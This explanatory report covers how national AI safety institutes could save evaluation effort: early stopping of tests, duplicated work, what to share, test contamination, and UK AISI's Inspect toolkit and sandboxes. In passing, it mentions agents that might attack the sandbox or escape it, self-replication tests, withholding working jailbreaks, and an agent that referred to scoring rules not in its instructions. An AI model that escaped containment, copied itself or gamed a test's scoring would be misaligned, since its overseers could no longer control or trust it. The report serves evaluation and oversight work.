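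Suppose an institute plans 2,000 trials, with 200 tasks repeated ten times each, and wants an interval for the model's success rate that is less than 5 percentage points wide. After 700 trials, the model has succeeded 630 times, or 90 per cent. If each trial is treated as independent, which is simpler than what optstop does, the interval runs from about 87.5 to 92.5 per cent. This is just under 5 points wide, so the institute can stop and save 1,300 trials. If the model had succeeded 350 times instead, the interval would run from about 46 to 54 per cent, and the institute would need nearly 1,900 trials in total to reach its target, because results vary most when the success rate is near 50 per cent.

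Suppose that it succeeded only three times in 700. The interval would be about 1.2 points wide, and a simple rule would end testing. But if the task is to help build a weapon, those three successes may be the test's most important finding. When the estimated rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target. The width becomes about 6 points, and testing continues.

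To measure the savings, Pilditch ran full tests of about 2,000 trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. The nine settings combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. The tool would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials, with an average of 81 per cent. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The average saving was 73 per cent for pass-or-fail tests. It was higher for tests with a continuous score, at 95 per cent, because each result carries more information.

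The evidence is promising but comes from the tool's developer and one basic design. The benchmarks consisted of questions and writing tasks, whereas the most expensive evaluations use agents that work for hours. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the rule for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately. In simulated pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. An institute should probably treat the reported intervals as a little too narrow.

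Savings may be smaller for agent evaluations. Five attempts at each of 40 break-in tasks make only 200 trials. At a 50 per cent success rate, the interval would still be about 15 points wide after all of them, so a test with a 5-point target would never stop early. With a 20-point target, it could stop after about 120 trials, and saving the other 80 might matter a great deal if each used a billion tokens. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) suggests trying the tool on finished evaluations first, then running it in the background during a full test, and only then allowing it to stop one.

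### When every institute economises in the same way

All these methods help an institute run its chosen tests with less effort, but they don't help it find out what other institutes have chosen. Suppose five institutes want to know how well a new model answers chemistry questions. Each plans 2,000 trials on the same benchmark and uses optstop to cut them to 400. Together they still run 2,000 trials, when one institute could have run 400 and shared the result. Some of the repetition might be a useful check, but nobody decided that five institutes needed to run the same test.

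Institutes have reasons to make the same choices. They want to test the same prominent models as soon as they come out, and they can all use the same free benchmarks. Their governments face similar decisions, so INESIA's advice to begin with the decision may lead several institutes to the same test. Beginning with light tests could increase the overlap, because every institute has the capacity to run them and may leave the more demanding tests to others. The Network's *Best Practice* suggests checking whether others have reported results on a benchmark before choosing it, but that search won't find tests that another institute has started but not yet reported.

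## Which work is done more than once, and how much could sharing save?

Institutes can repeat one another's work in at least five ways: building the same software, writing the same tests, testing the same model for the same risk, researching the same question, or asking a developer for the same information. Some of this repetition provides a useful check or meets a local need, and the rest is avoidable.

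### Software and tests

Software is the best documented case. UK AISI released Inspect, its free toolkit for testing language models, in May 2024. Singapore launched another free toolkit, Project Moonshot, on 31 May, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches One of the World's First LLM Evaluation Toolkits* (2024). Japan's institute released a third in September 2025, according to AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026).

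The three tools have different users. UK AISI runs many of its own tests of advanced models on Inspect. *Project Moonshot*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes Singapore's toolkit as mainly for companies that want to check their applications. The toolkit can also test how well an application handles local languages and culture. Japan's tool follows a national guide with ten things to check, from toxic output to data quality. But all three teams probably needed much of the same code to send prompts to a model, store its replies and score them.

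Early sharing could have helped the British and Singaporean teams most. They finished within weeks of each other, so neither could have started from the other's published code. To divide the work, they would have had to talk while they were still building. Japan's institute released its tool 16 months after Inspect and could have started from the published version, though it isn't clear whether it did.

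Besides a toolkit, an institute needs a sandbox for running untrusted code, a way to track its use of developers' models, and computers that can host large models. UK AISI claims in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* that every serious testing team builds much of this from scratch. It has published a guide to its own systems so that other teams don't have to start from nothing. UK AISI has an interest in promoting its tools, but the claim is plausible, and most of this repetition looks avoidable because a sandbox works in much the same way at one institute as at another.

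Tests are harder to judge. Even for a public benchmark, someone has to write code that presents the questions and scores the answers. UK AISI started Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, partly because organisations often struggled with this work. The library now has more than 200 tests. An institute that writes its own code for one of them gains little unless it wants to check the library's version.

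Institutes keep many of their other tests private, so outsiders can't tell how often two of them have written the same one. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the ISED website, recommends holding back a large proportion of test questions to keep them out of training data. Two institutes could therefore write very similar chemistry questions without knowing it. The duplication would not be a complete waste, because if one set leaked, the other might still work.

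Japan's institute avoided repeating some work when it wrote its guide on what to test. It first studied two US documents and a Singaporean catalogue of tests, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*. It could do this because those documents were already public.

### Models, research questions and requests to developers

Governments also want to test the same models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model for testing. In October, Britain's AI minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI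 models, minister says*).

If the US tests a model first and the UK then tests it for the same risk, the British result may be a useful check on the American one. But if the British testers can't see the American methods or results, they have to start from nothing and don't know which findings most need checking. The two countries' institutes can also share a test, as UK AISI and CAISI did in July for the Chinese model Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

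Research questions overlap too. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues pointed out that most institutes were doing general evaluations with nothing specific to their own country. They thought each new institute might therefore add less than the one before. Advice on reporting test results is a small example of the overlap. NIST and the Network had already published guidance covering the subject when the Canadian institute published its own in July 2026. The Canadian staff acknowledged this and extended their advice beyond automated tests.

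The Canadian advice is also part of a series in which Network members divided the questions well. The Network published a list of open questions in February. UK AISI reported in July that France then wrote about priorities, Singapore about testing whole systems, and Canada about what to disclose. If each had written about all three subjects, they would have produced nine papers instead of three, probably without tripling the number of ideas.

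A developer whose model interests several governments may have to answer the same questions several times. These exchanges are private, and there is no documented case of two institutes sending the same request. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but objected that it and US CAISI used different standards. Thurnherr thinks that institutes could reduce the burden on companies by agreeing on methods. A standard form for basic facts, such as a model's version and settings, would be a simple start. It would save more time for developers than for institutes, but institutes that depend on voluntary access have a reason to reduce developers' work.

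### Has anyone measured the overlap?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much the institutes' research agendas or publications overlap. The papers that discuss duplication treat it as plausible and don't count cases. For example, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argues that sharing test results would minimize repeated effort, and that it might be wasteful for every country to have its own institute. This paper isn't independent of the other two, because Guest and Araujo also wrote the 2024 study of the first institutes and gave Thurnherr feedback on her paper, and *Key questions* adapts some of its examples from her draft.

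Some of the data needed for a rough count of duplicated work already exist. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers from many organisations, including UK AISI. Someone could add the other institutes' papers and count how many deal with the same question. This would miss unpublished work, including whatever US CAISI has done since it stopped publishing, and count some useful replications as overlap. The institutes could get better evidence by recording each time a partner's plans led them to drop or change a project.

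### A model of one shared tool

A simple model with illustrative numbers can at least show when sharing would save work. Suppose ten institutes need the same testing tool, and building it takes 12 staff-months (a staff-month is one person's work for a month). If each institute builds its own, they spend 120 staff-months in total.

Suppose instead that one institute builds the tool and shares it before the others start. It spends 12 staff-months building the tool and 6 packaging it, which means writing instructions, removing anything secret and answering questions. Each of the other nine spends 2 staff-months adapting the tool to its own systems. The total is 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 staff-months, so sharing saves 84.

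With N institutes, a building cost F, an adaptation cost a for each adopter and a packaging cost c, the saving is:

(N − 1)(F − a) − c

This assumes that the partners have not started. If each has already done a fraction t of the building, it can avoid only the rest, and the saving falls to:

(N − 1)((1 − t)F − a) − c

| Share of the building partners have done | Saving with nine partners | With three partners | With one partner |
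|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 24 | 4 |
| A quarter | 57 | 15 | 1 |
| Half | 30 | 6 | −2 |
| Three quarters | 3 | −3 | −5 |

With nine partners, sharing stops saving effort once they have done about 78 per cent of the work. With one partner, it barely saves any even at the start, because that partner's saving alone has to make up for all the effort of packaging the research.

If each of the nine partners has one person building the tool full time, a month's delay in sharing it leads to nine staff-months of duplicated work. If each has a team of three, it leads to 27. Packaging the tool can cause much of the delay. Suppose the nine partners each have one person start building on the day the first institute starts to package its finished tool. If one person does the packaging, it takes six months. By then the partners are halfway through, and the saving has fallen from 84 staff-months to 30.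 The first institute could prevent this by telling the partners on the first day that the tool was coming, so that they could work on something else until it arrived.

The institute that shares a tool also spends time packaging it and saves nothing on that tool, while each partner saves ten staff-months. It gains if its partners share tools in return. If the ten institutes needed ten such tools and each built and shared one, each would spend 36 staff-months instead of 120. Their budgets are so unequal that UK AISI would probably build more than its share. It might still benefit, as Thurnherr argues, if its partners spent the time they saved on goals it shares.

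### Why institutes choose the same problems

The model assumes that all ten institutes would have built the same thing. This is plausible for basic software, but less so for research. Suppose that there are 20 research problems and each institute chooses one at random without telling the others. The chance that a particular institute misses a particular problem is 19 in 20, or 0.95, and the chance that all ten miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. On average, the ten institutes therefore cover:

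20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8.0 problems

About two of the ten projects repeat another institute's. The chance that all ten institutes choose different problems is only 6.5 per cent, though they could easily avoid overlap by comparing plans.

Real institutes don't choose their work at random, and they sometimes agree on joint priorities. For example, the Canadian, British and US institutes intended to work together on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the social systems that use AI, according to ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

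Shared priorities increase the overlap unless institutes also agree on who will do what. Suppose five of the 20 problems are priorities, and each institute has an 80 per cent chance of choosing one of them. Each institute then has a 16 per cent chance of choosing any particular priority, and about a 1.3 per cent chance of choosing any particular one of the other 15 problems. On average, the institutes cover 4.1 of the priorities and 1.9 of the others, or about six problems in all, so about four of the ten projects are now repeats.

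This may be acceptable if the five priorities matter far more than the rest and need several teams. Institutes can also share a priority without repeating the work. Australia and Canada led a joint research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content for the whole Network, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's briefing for the minister, the Canadian institute signed a partnership with UK AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

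The overlap figures also suggest that institutes should not package everything. In the random case, packaging all eight distinct projects for partners would take 48 staff-months, at 6 each. Avoiding the two repeats would save only 20, at 10 each, for a net loss of 28. This count leaves out anything partners might learn from the other projects. Even so, it would usually be better to exchange short descriptions of all planned work and package only what several partners want to use.

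### When sharing saves less

An adopter may need far more than 2 staff-months to make local changes. Companies that tried the Japanese tool with AISI Japan found too few ready-made test datasets for different uses, the institute reports. They also wanted the tool to cover Japanese views of public order and morality, which a foreign toolkit is unlikely to include. If adaptation took 8 staff-months, sharing at the start would save 30 staff-months instead of 84. If the partners were already halfway through building their own versions, they would do better to finish them, and the packaging work would be wasted. There is little evidence on how much work adaptation takes in practice, although UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, tried Inspect for three months before giving up its own framework.

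Shared work may also be poor, especially if it is unfinished. Suppose each partner adapts the tool but has a 40 per cent chance of finding that it doesn't work and having to build its own. Sharing at the start would then save about 41 staff-months on average. If the first institute waited until the partners were a quarter of the way through building their own tools, and used the time to fix faults and reduce the risk to 10 per cent, the saving would be about 49. If it waited until they were halfway through and reduced the risk to 5 per cent, the saving would be only about 27, so in this example only the shorter delay is worthwhile.

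The case for early sharing is therefore stronger for plans than for software that barely runs. But Thurnherr warns that a mistaken strategy may be harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others. A fault in a shared tool could mislead all ten institutes at once, which is one reason for them to keep doing some work separately.

The model counts every staff-month saved as equally useful, but some of the people freed may lack the skills for the next problem. An engineer who no longer has to build a testing tool can probably improve other software, but can't take over a test of biological weapons knowledge. In the original example, the nine partners free a total of 90 staff-months. If they can use only half of that time well, the gain is 45 staff-months, or 39 after subtracting the six needed for packaging.

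Sharing also takes work before anyone benefits. Thurnherr notes that an institute spends time and money acquiring information, working out what to share and sharing it. If partners expect something that doesn't exist yet, such as a summary written for them, the institute has to produce that too. She leaves these costs out of her framework for deciding what to share. In the model, they are part of the packaging cost, which the institute incurs even if nobody uses the result.

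Sharing a short note about planned work takes much less staff time than sharing a packaged tool. Suppose that the note takes two days to write, and someone at each of the nine partners spends half a day checking it against their own plans, for a total of 6.5 days. If the note leads one partner to drop a duplicate project of 12 staff-months, or about 240 working days, the time saved would be enough to write and check about 37 such notes. If lawyers and security staff spent another 20 days clearing each note, it would be enough for only nine. Institutes would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance which facts about a project they can share without a full review.

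Ten institutes that exchanged notes in pairs would have to maintain 45 separate relationships. Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network could eventually have a clearing house for information. Each institute could then send its plans there and check what others had planned before starting a project. Someone would have to keep the list of plans up to date, because an old entry might lead an institute to avoid a problem that nobody was working on any more.

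## What can be shared early, and what has to be held back?

Institutes can share plans and results quickly only if they have already decided which kinds of information are safe to share. In Thurnherr's approach, an institute starts with information that would help its partners, perhaps by saving them work or building trust. It then checks whether the information includes anything sensitive or proprietary, such as a company's trade secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or harm national security, for example by making misuse easier.

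If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is uncertain, it decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities. The table gives Thurnherr's names for the three groups and her examples.

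| Default | Thurnherr's name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the Network | "No Brainers" | Research agendas and open questions; lessons from setting up an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; evaluation infrastructure; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | "Gray Area" | Preliminary research results; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and forecasts; test results, once the model is public |
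| Withhold from the Network | "High Trust" | Test results before the model is public; access to an unreleased model; company secrets such as the model itself; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr puts research agendas in the group that is safest to share early, because sharing them helps partners avoid repeating work and shows that the institute wants to cooperate. She also includes evaluation infrastructure, because sharing it lets other institutes contribute to testing sooner. Her example is UK AISI's Inspect, which is already public.

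Sharing preliminary results could also prevent repeated work, but if nobody checks them first, they may reveal ideas for making AI more capable. Sharing detailed methods would let more institutes run a test, but those methods may include techniques for bringing out a dangerous ability, which a criminal could also use.

Test results become less sensitive on the day a model is released. Before then, a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival government. Afterward, sharing detailed results helps institutes agree on what the leading models can do, but a developer may still object if an institute shares them without asking. Thurnherr applies the same caution to tests that an institute runs entirely after release, which seems a little strict, since anyone with access to the public model could run similar tests.

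### The most useful information is often riskier

Thurnherr wants institutes to share four things early, but under her framework, only research agendas and software are safe to share by default. Institutes have to decide case by case whether to share preliminary results and detailed evaluation methods.

Suppose a biology test takes 12 staff-months: one for the plan, two for software, six for writing and checking questions, and three for elicitation. A partner running the same test saves at most three staff-months if it receives only the plan and the software. Saving any of the other nine depends on information that the first institute has to review case by case before sharing.

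A partner that reads the plan and doesn't need to run the test itself could wait for the results and save all 12 staff-months. But if the test is of an unreleased model, the first institute may not be able to share the results until the model is public. A partner that has to advise its government before then might still build its own test.

### Misuse and the trust of developers

To grade a model's answers about weapons, an institute needs an answer key, which would also be useful to someone trying to build a weapon. Results can be risky to share even without the key, because criminals could learn from a report which model gives good advice on a dangerous task.

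The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that have the file. Suppose each one has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 4 per cent if two institutes have it, and about 18 per cent if all ten members of the Network do. In reality the chances would differ between institutes, and the one with the weakest security might account for most of the risk.

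Adan and colleagues therefore suggest that institutes might share methods for national security tests only with partners that have secure systems and whose governments already exchange intelligence. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so the Network's other six members might receive less. This is awkward because these tests are one of the main reasons for having government institutes. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run them, because they require access to very sensitive knowledge.

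Institutes also have to protect what developers tell them. Several developers already give national institutes and other outside bodies many details of their own evaluations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Thurnherr thinks a company that loses trust in an institute may stop sharing these details unless the law requires it to. An institute without legal powers might not know what to ask for. Adan and colleagues add that companies may be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if they expect the results to spread.

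The concern is plausible, but Thurnherr gives no example of a company that withdrew access because an institute shared its results. An institute could reduce the risk by asking, when it negotiates access, for permission to share certain kinds of results with partners. A developer may agree more easily before anyone knows whether the results are embarrassing.

### How published questions spoil a test

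Contamination happens when a test's questions enter a model's training data, so that the model can recite the answers without working them out. Neither of Thurnherr's questions covers this. Publishing a set of grammar questions could make them useless as a test, even though they contain no trade secrets and would not help criminals.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately training small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. Models that had seen up to ten copies scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, because the models had memorised solutions without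 learning any mathematics they could apply to new problems.

The largest model tested had 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, so the figure of 100 copies may not apply to leading models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on additional fresh text weakened the effect.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from November, also reports evidence from four public base models released by companies. Base models can continue a text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers.

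Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a test of science and common sense. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score on 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it may also miss some contamination, since a model can learn from a question without reproducing it.

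The researchers found signs of the same problem in agents. On 9 of 63 computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro referred to scoring rules that were not in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate.

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination but cannot undo it. A developer can strengthen a safeguard after someone reveals a weakness in it, but an institute whose questions have leaked has to write new ones. In the imagined biology test, that would take up to six staff-months.

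Sharing questions privately with a partner does not in itself contaminate a test, but the partner might publish them by mistake, and it sends them to the developer whenever it runs them on the developer's servers. Institutes that share private questions therefore need developers to promise not to train on them. The *M-GATE* paper lists such guarantees among the proposed remedies, along with withholding or encrypting the test data.

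### Different details for different readers

In its advice on the ISED website, the Canadian institute favours as much transparency as possible. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to explain what a test was for, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are and whether they have conflicts of interest. It would withhold dangerous datasets, methods that could help people misuse models and, to prevent contamination, a large proportion of test questions.

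The Canadian institute's approach differs from Thurnherr's framework mainly in considering three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result, but not enough to copy a dangerous method. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including weaknesses in their safeguards, so they can fix them.

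A jailbreak, for example, is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so a leaked one would clearly help with misuse. Under Thurnherr's second question, institutes would therefore withhold a working jailbreak from the Network. The Canadian institute's advice is more permissive towards partner institutes. It would still keep jailbreak methods from the public, but it names the Network's members among the bodies that could receive them securely.

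Separating the audiences seems better for a finding with several parts, because an institute can share the harmless parts without waiting for a decision on the rest. But the Canadian advice is about reporting evaluations and barely covers plans or preliminary results, so Thurnherr's framework is more useful for deciding what to share early. The Canadian advice also comes from one member rather than the whole Network, which still listed what to share as an open question in February 2026, according to UK AISI.

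### Learning about a test without seeing all of it

When the contents of a dataset are too dangerous to share, the Canadian institute suggests sharing metadata instead, such as the number of questions, their subjects and languages, when experts wrote them and how they checked the answers. A partner planning a similar dataset can recognize the overlap from a description like "300 questions on laboratory work with viruses, written by 12 experts" without seeing any of the questions.

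The partner may need more than this if it wants to write a similar test. The institute can give it synthetic examples, which are invented questions in the same format as the real ones. A synthetic question might ask why an experiment with a harmless microbe failed, while the real questions deal with dangerous viruses. The partner can use these examples to check whether its software can run and score such questions. It won't learn much from them about how difficult the real questions are, so the institute should also share how well experts did on the real ones.

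An institute can check for contamination by publishing some of its test questions and holding out the rest. Suppose it writes 300 harmless questions, publishes 60 chosen at random and keeps 240. A year later, a model gets 80 per cent of the published questions right but only 55 per cent of the held-out ones. The gap is 25 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 13 to 37), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model has probably trained on the published questions or on similar ones made from them, which makes 55 per cent the better estimate of its ability.

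Partners can benefit from held-out questions without receiving them, by asking the institute that wrote the questions to run a model on them and send back the score. This takes the institute some time, but much less than each partner would need to write its own private test.

For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement between developers and outside experts. A developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body such as an institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Institutes could do this for one another. If the Canadian institute examined a secret British test and confirmed that the scoring was sound, the other eight members might not need to see the test. They would be relying on one reviewer, so its statement should explain what it checked.

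### A biology test from plan to publication

Suppose an institute spends eight months on the test described above to find out whether a new model could help someone with little training carry out laboratory work with viruses. The table gives one possible plan for sharing that work. It draws on Thurnherr's framework, the Canadian advice and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The last of these divides information into what evaluators can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. The Forum's members are AI developers, so it has an interest in limiting what evaluators disclose.

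| Stage | All Network members | Close allies or the developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (month 1) | Research question, approximate size, dates and a contact person | Allies: detailed account of how an attack could happen | Research question |
| Writing questions (months 2 to 5) | Metadata, synthetic examples and software | Allies: some real questions, after vetting | Nothing yet |
| Trial on public models (month 6) | Faults in the test and, if safe, early scores | Allies: elicitation methods | Nothing yet |
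| Test of the unreleased model (month 7) | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | Developer: full findings, including weak safeguards | Nothing yet |
| After release (month 8) | Detailed results, if safe | Allies: more sensitive results | Main findings, human baseline, outline of the method and limitations |

Sharing the plan may take little extra work. The Network's *Best Practice* describes it as good practice to preregister, which means deciding on the experiments and approving draft reports before setting up the model for testing. An institute that does this already has a written plan and only needs to remove the sensitive parts.

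The institute also has to decide which questions an ally can see. *Best Practice* suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's questions to adjust the elicitation and saving 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. If the test has 300 questions, the institute could let a vetted ally help with elicitation on 225 of them and keep 75 to itself. If the 225 leaked, the institute could still score models on the other 75, but less precisely. At a score of 50 per cent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full test.

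Some preliminary results are both safe to share and urgent. For example, the trial in month 6 might show that the automatic grader disagrees with human experts on one answer in five. Sharing this would reveal nothing about viruses or any company's secrets. Partners may be using the same grader, and if the institute waits until publication to tell them, they could spend two more months collecting unreliable scores.

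How much the institute can share in months 7 and 8 depends on its findings. If the model does badly, some experts the Forum consulted think the institute should disclose more, so that outsiders can check the reassuring conclusion. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum suggests that researchers might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. But then detailed reports would mainly cover harmless models, and readers could infer from a vague report that something was wrong. The institute can reduce this problem by deciding in month 1 what every public report will contain.

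If the institute finds a specific weakness in the safeguards, the Forum recommends telling only those who need to know, such as the developer. The institute could tell more people once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. Many experts wanted to publish elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the Forum recommends sharing the details only with trusted experts. It suggests that evaluators could still publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent on elicitation.

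### UK AISI's published research agenda

UK AISI shared its plans publicly when it released a research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's work on risks such as cyber attacks, crime and AI systems that escape human control, along with research on making AI safer. UK AISI says it wants to encourage others to work on these problems, attract funding to the field and find collaborators.

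Partners could read about some of UK AISI's work in the agenda before it was published. For example, UK AISI had built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and expected to release the details shortly. It also planned to study how extra computing at test time affects what agents can do. Its study of token budgets in cyber tests came out in March 2026, so readers of the agenda knew of UK AISI's interest in the subject about ten months earlier.

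A partner would have found it harder to use the agenda to avoid duplication. UK AISI describes its lists of future research as samples, and mostly doesn't say when a project will start or how far it has got. A partner could have learned that UK AISI planned to compare how well people do cyber tasks with AI models and with only the internet, but not tell whether to wait for the results. UK AISI also left out the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers scientific abilities that could be misused, so a partner planning the biology test above would have learned almost nothing about whether UK AISI was already building one.

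An institute may tell partners more in private than it publishes. UK AISI says in the agenda that it shares findings mainly with the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners, while engaging "broadly" with the Network and other governments. Thurnherr similarly distinguishes trusted allies from the Network as a whole.

Other institutes publish at least some of their plans, such as the joint agenda on AI-generated content and the Canadian projects that CIFAR announced. It is less clear how many publish a general agenda like UK AISI's. Partners may have to ask US CAISI about its plans directly, since it no longer publishes its research. A public agenda helps attract researchers and funding, but a private list of projects with start dates and contact names would probably prevent more duplication.

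### Weaknesses of the framework

Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are too broad and that future research should split them up. "Detailed evaluation methods", for instance, could mean the scoring rules for a history quiz or instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. Software ranges from Inspect, which is safe to publish, to an agent that an institute has tuned to be as good as possible at hacking. An official who classified that agent as evaluation infrastructure would share it by default.

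The ratings are her own judgements. She marks each category as low risk, high risk or unclear, without estimating how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same document. The two questions also don't cover the size of the benefit. A test method that would save nine partners 90 staff-months and a forecast that would save them nothing can both end up in the group for case-by-case decisions, though an institute would do better to review the test method first. The framework also leaves out the dangers of everyone relying on the same approach or being stuck with a bad one.

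She wrote the framework for the UK and US institutes as they were in early 2025, and expected it to need frequent changes. Developers' trust may matter less to the EU AI Office, which has legal powers over the companies it examines. It may also matter less in the US if the government makes early access to models compulsory. The advice to share sensitive results with a trusted ally has also become harder to apply, because the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers at first. UK AISI and US CAISI still tested Kimi K3 together, but neither can assume that the other will share what it finds before a release.

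## How much work does shared testing software save?

Shared testing software probably saves a new institute months of engineering, but the available evidence measures how many people use it rather than the time saved. The main example is Inspect, the toolkit that UK AISI released in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair at the time, hoped it would be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes", according to *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Its open-source licence allows anyone to use it, and Interoperable Europe, an EU website, notes that outsiders can extend it with their own packages.

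### How Inspect runs a test

*Inspect*, the documentation for UK AISI's testing toolkit, divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with a column of inputs for the model and a column of targets, which are either the right answers or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure the model follows. The simplest sends the model the input and collects its reply. Others ask the model to reason step by step, have it criticise its own answer, or run it as an agent with tools. The scorer compares the result with the target, either by matching text or by asking another model to judge.

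One of the examples defines a whole test in fewer than 20 lines of code. It tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry after Noah has left, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it, with "pantry" as the target answer. The solver makes the model reason, answer and then criticise its answer. The scorer uses a language model to mark the replies, because they are likely to be complicated.

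The hypothetical test with 40 break-in tasks would have the same parts. Each row of the dataset would contain the instructions for one task and the secret line of text. The solver would be an agent with a command line and a to-do list, as in UK AISI's example of a hacking task. The scorer would check whether the agent's answer included the secret text. Inspect also logs each run, so a colleague can see what the agent did and how it scored.

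A partner institute with copies of these files could run the test on another model by changing the model's name in one command. Inspect can already connect to more than a dozen model services and to models on an institute's own computers. The partner wouldn't have to rewrite the tasks, the agent or the scoring. It would still need access to the model, and it would have to adjust the elicitation and read the transcripts, so shared code saves little of the work that must be repeated for each new model. Shared code can help a bit with human baselines, because Inspect has a feature that lets a person do the same computing tasks as the agent.

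### Ready-made tests and sandboxes

UK AISI created the Inspect Evals library with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, has managed the library under contract to UK AISI, and its staff describe the work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). Volunteers join a five-week programme in which one manager oversees five to ten engineers. Each volunteer plans how to turn a published benchmark into an Inspect test, writes the code and has others review it.

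The volunteers then run a leading model on part of the benchmark to see whether its score is within 5 per cent of the published result. It often isn't, because researchers tend not to publish every setting they used. The original code may also have bugs. Someone then has to find the cause. To limit costs, volunteers often check only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions or stop after spending $100, so they can miss rare faults.

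The library had more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025. By May 2026 it had over 120, which contained more than 200 separate tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. UK AISI was probably counting the tasks when it wrote of "200+ pre-built evaluations" that June.

Tests of agents also need a sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, offers three. The first uses Docker, a common program for running software in containers, and is the easiest to set up. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages many containers at once and suits larger simulated networks. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and is for high-risk tests. In all three, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI chose this design partly for security, though it warns that a future agent might try to attack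 Inspect from inside the sandbox.

The toolkit also includes a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. Testers decide separately which tools the model may use, how hard it should be to escape into the host computer, and which outside systems the model can reach. A grammar quiz needs no tools. An agent that writes code could run in a container with no internet connection, and a test of whether an agent can escape should use a virtual machine.

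### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the systems it had spent two years building. The guide has five layers. The last column below gives examples of what an institute would otherwise have to build itself.

| Layer | What UK AISI provides | What a new institute would otherwise build |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | A framework for repeatable tests of models from different developers, including agents | Code to question models, run agents, score answers and keep logs |
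| Isolate | Ways to match containment to the risk of a test | Sandboxes and rules for choosing between them |
| Connect | A link between researchers and developers' models, with audit and cost controls | Records of who used which model, and limits on spending |
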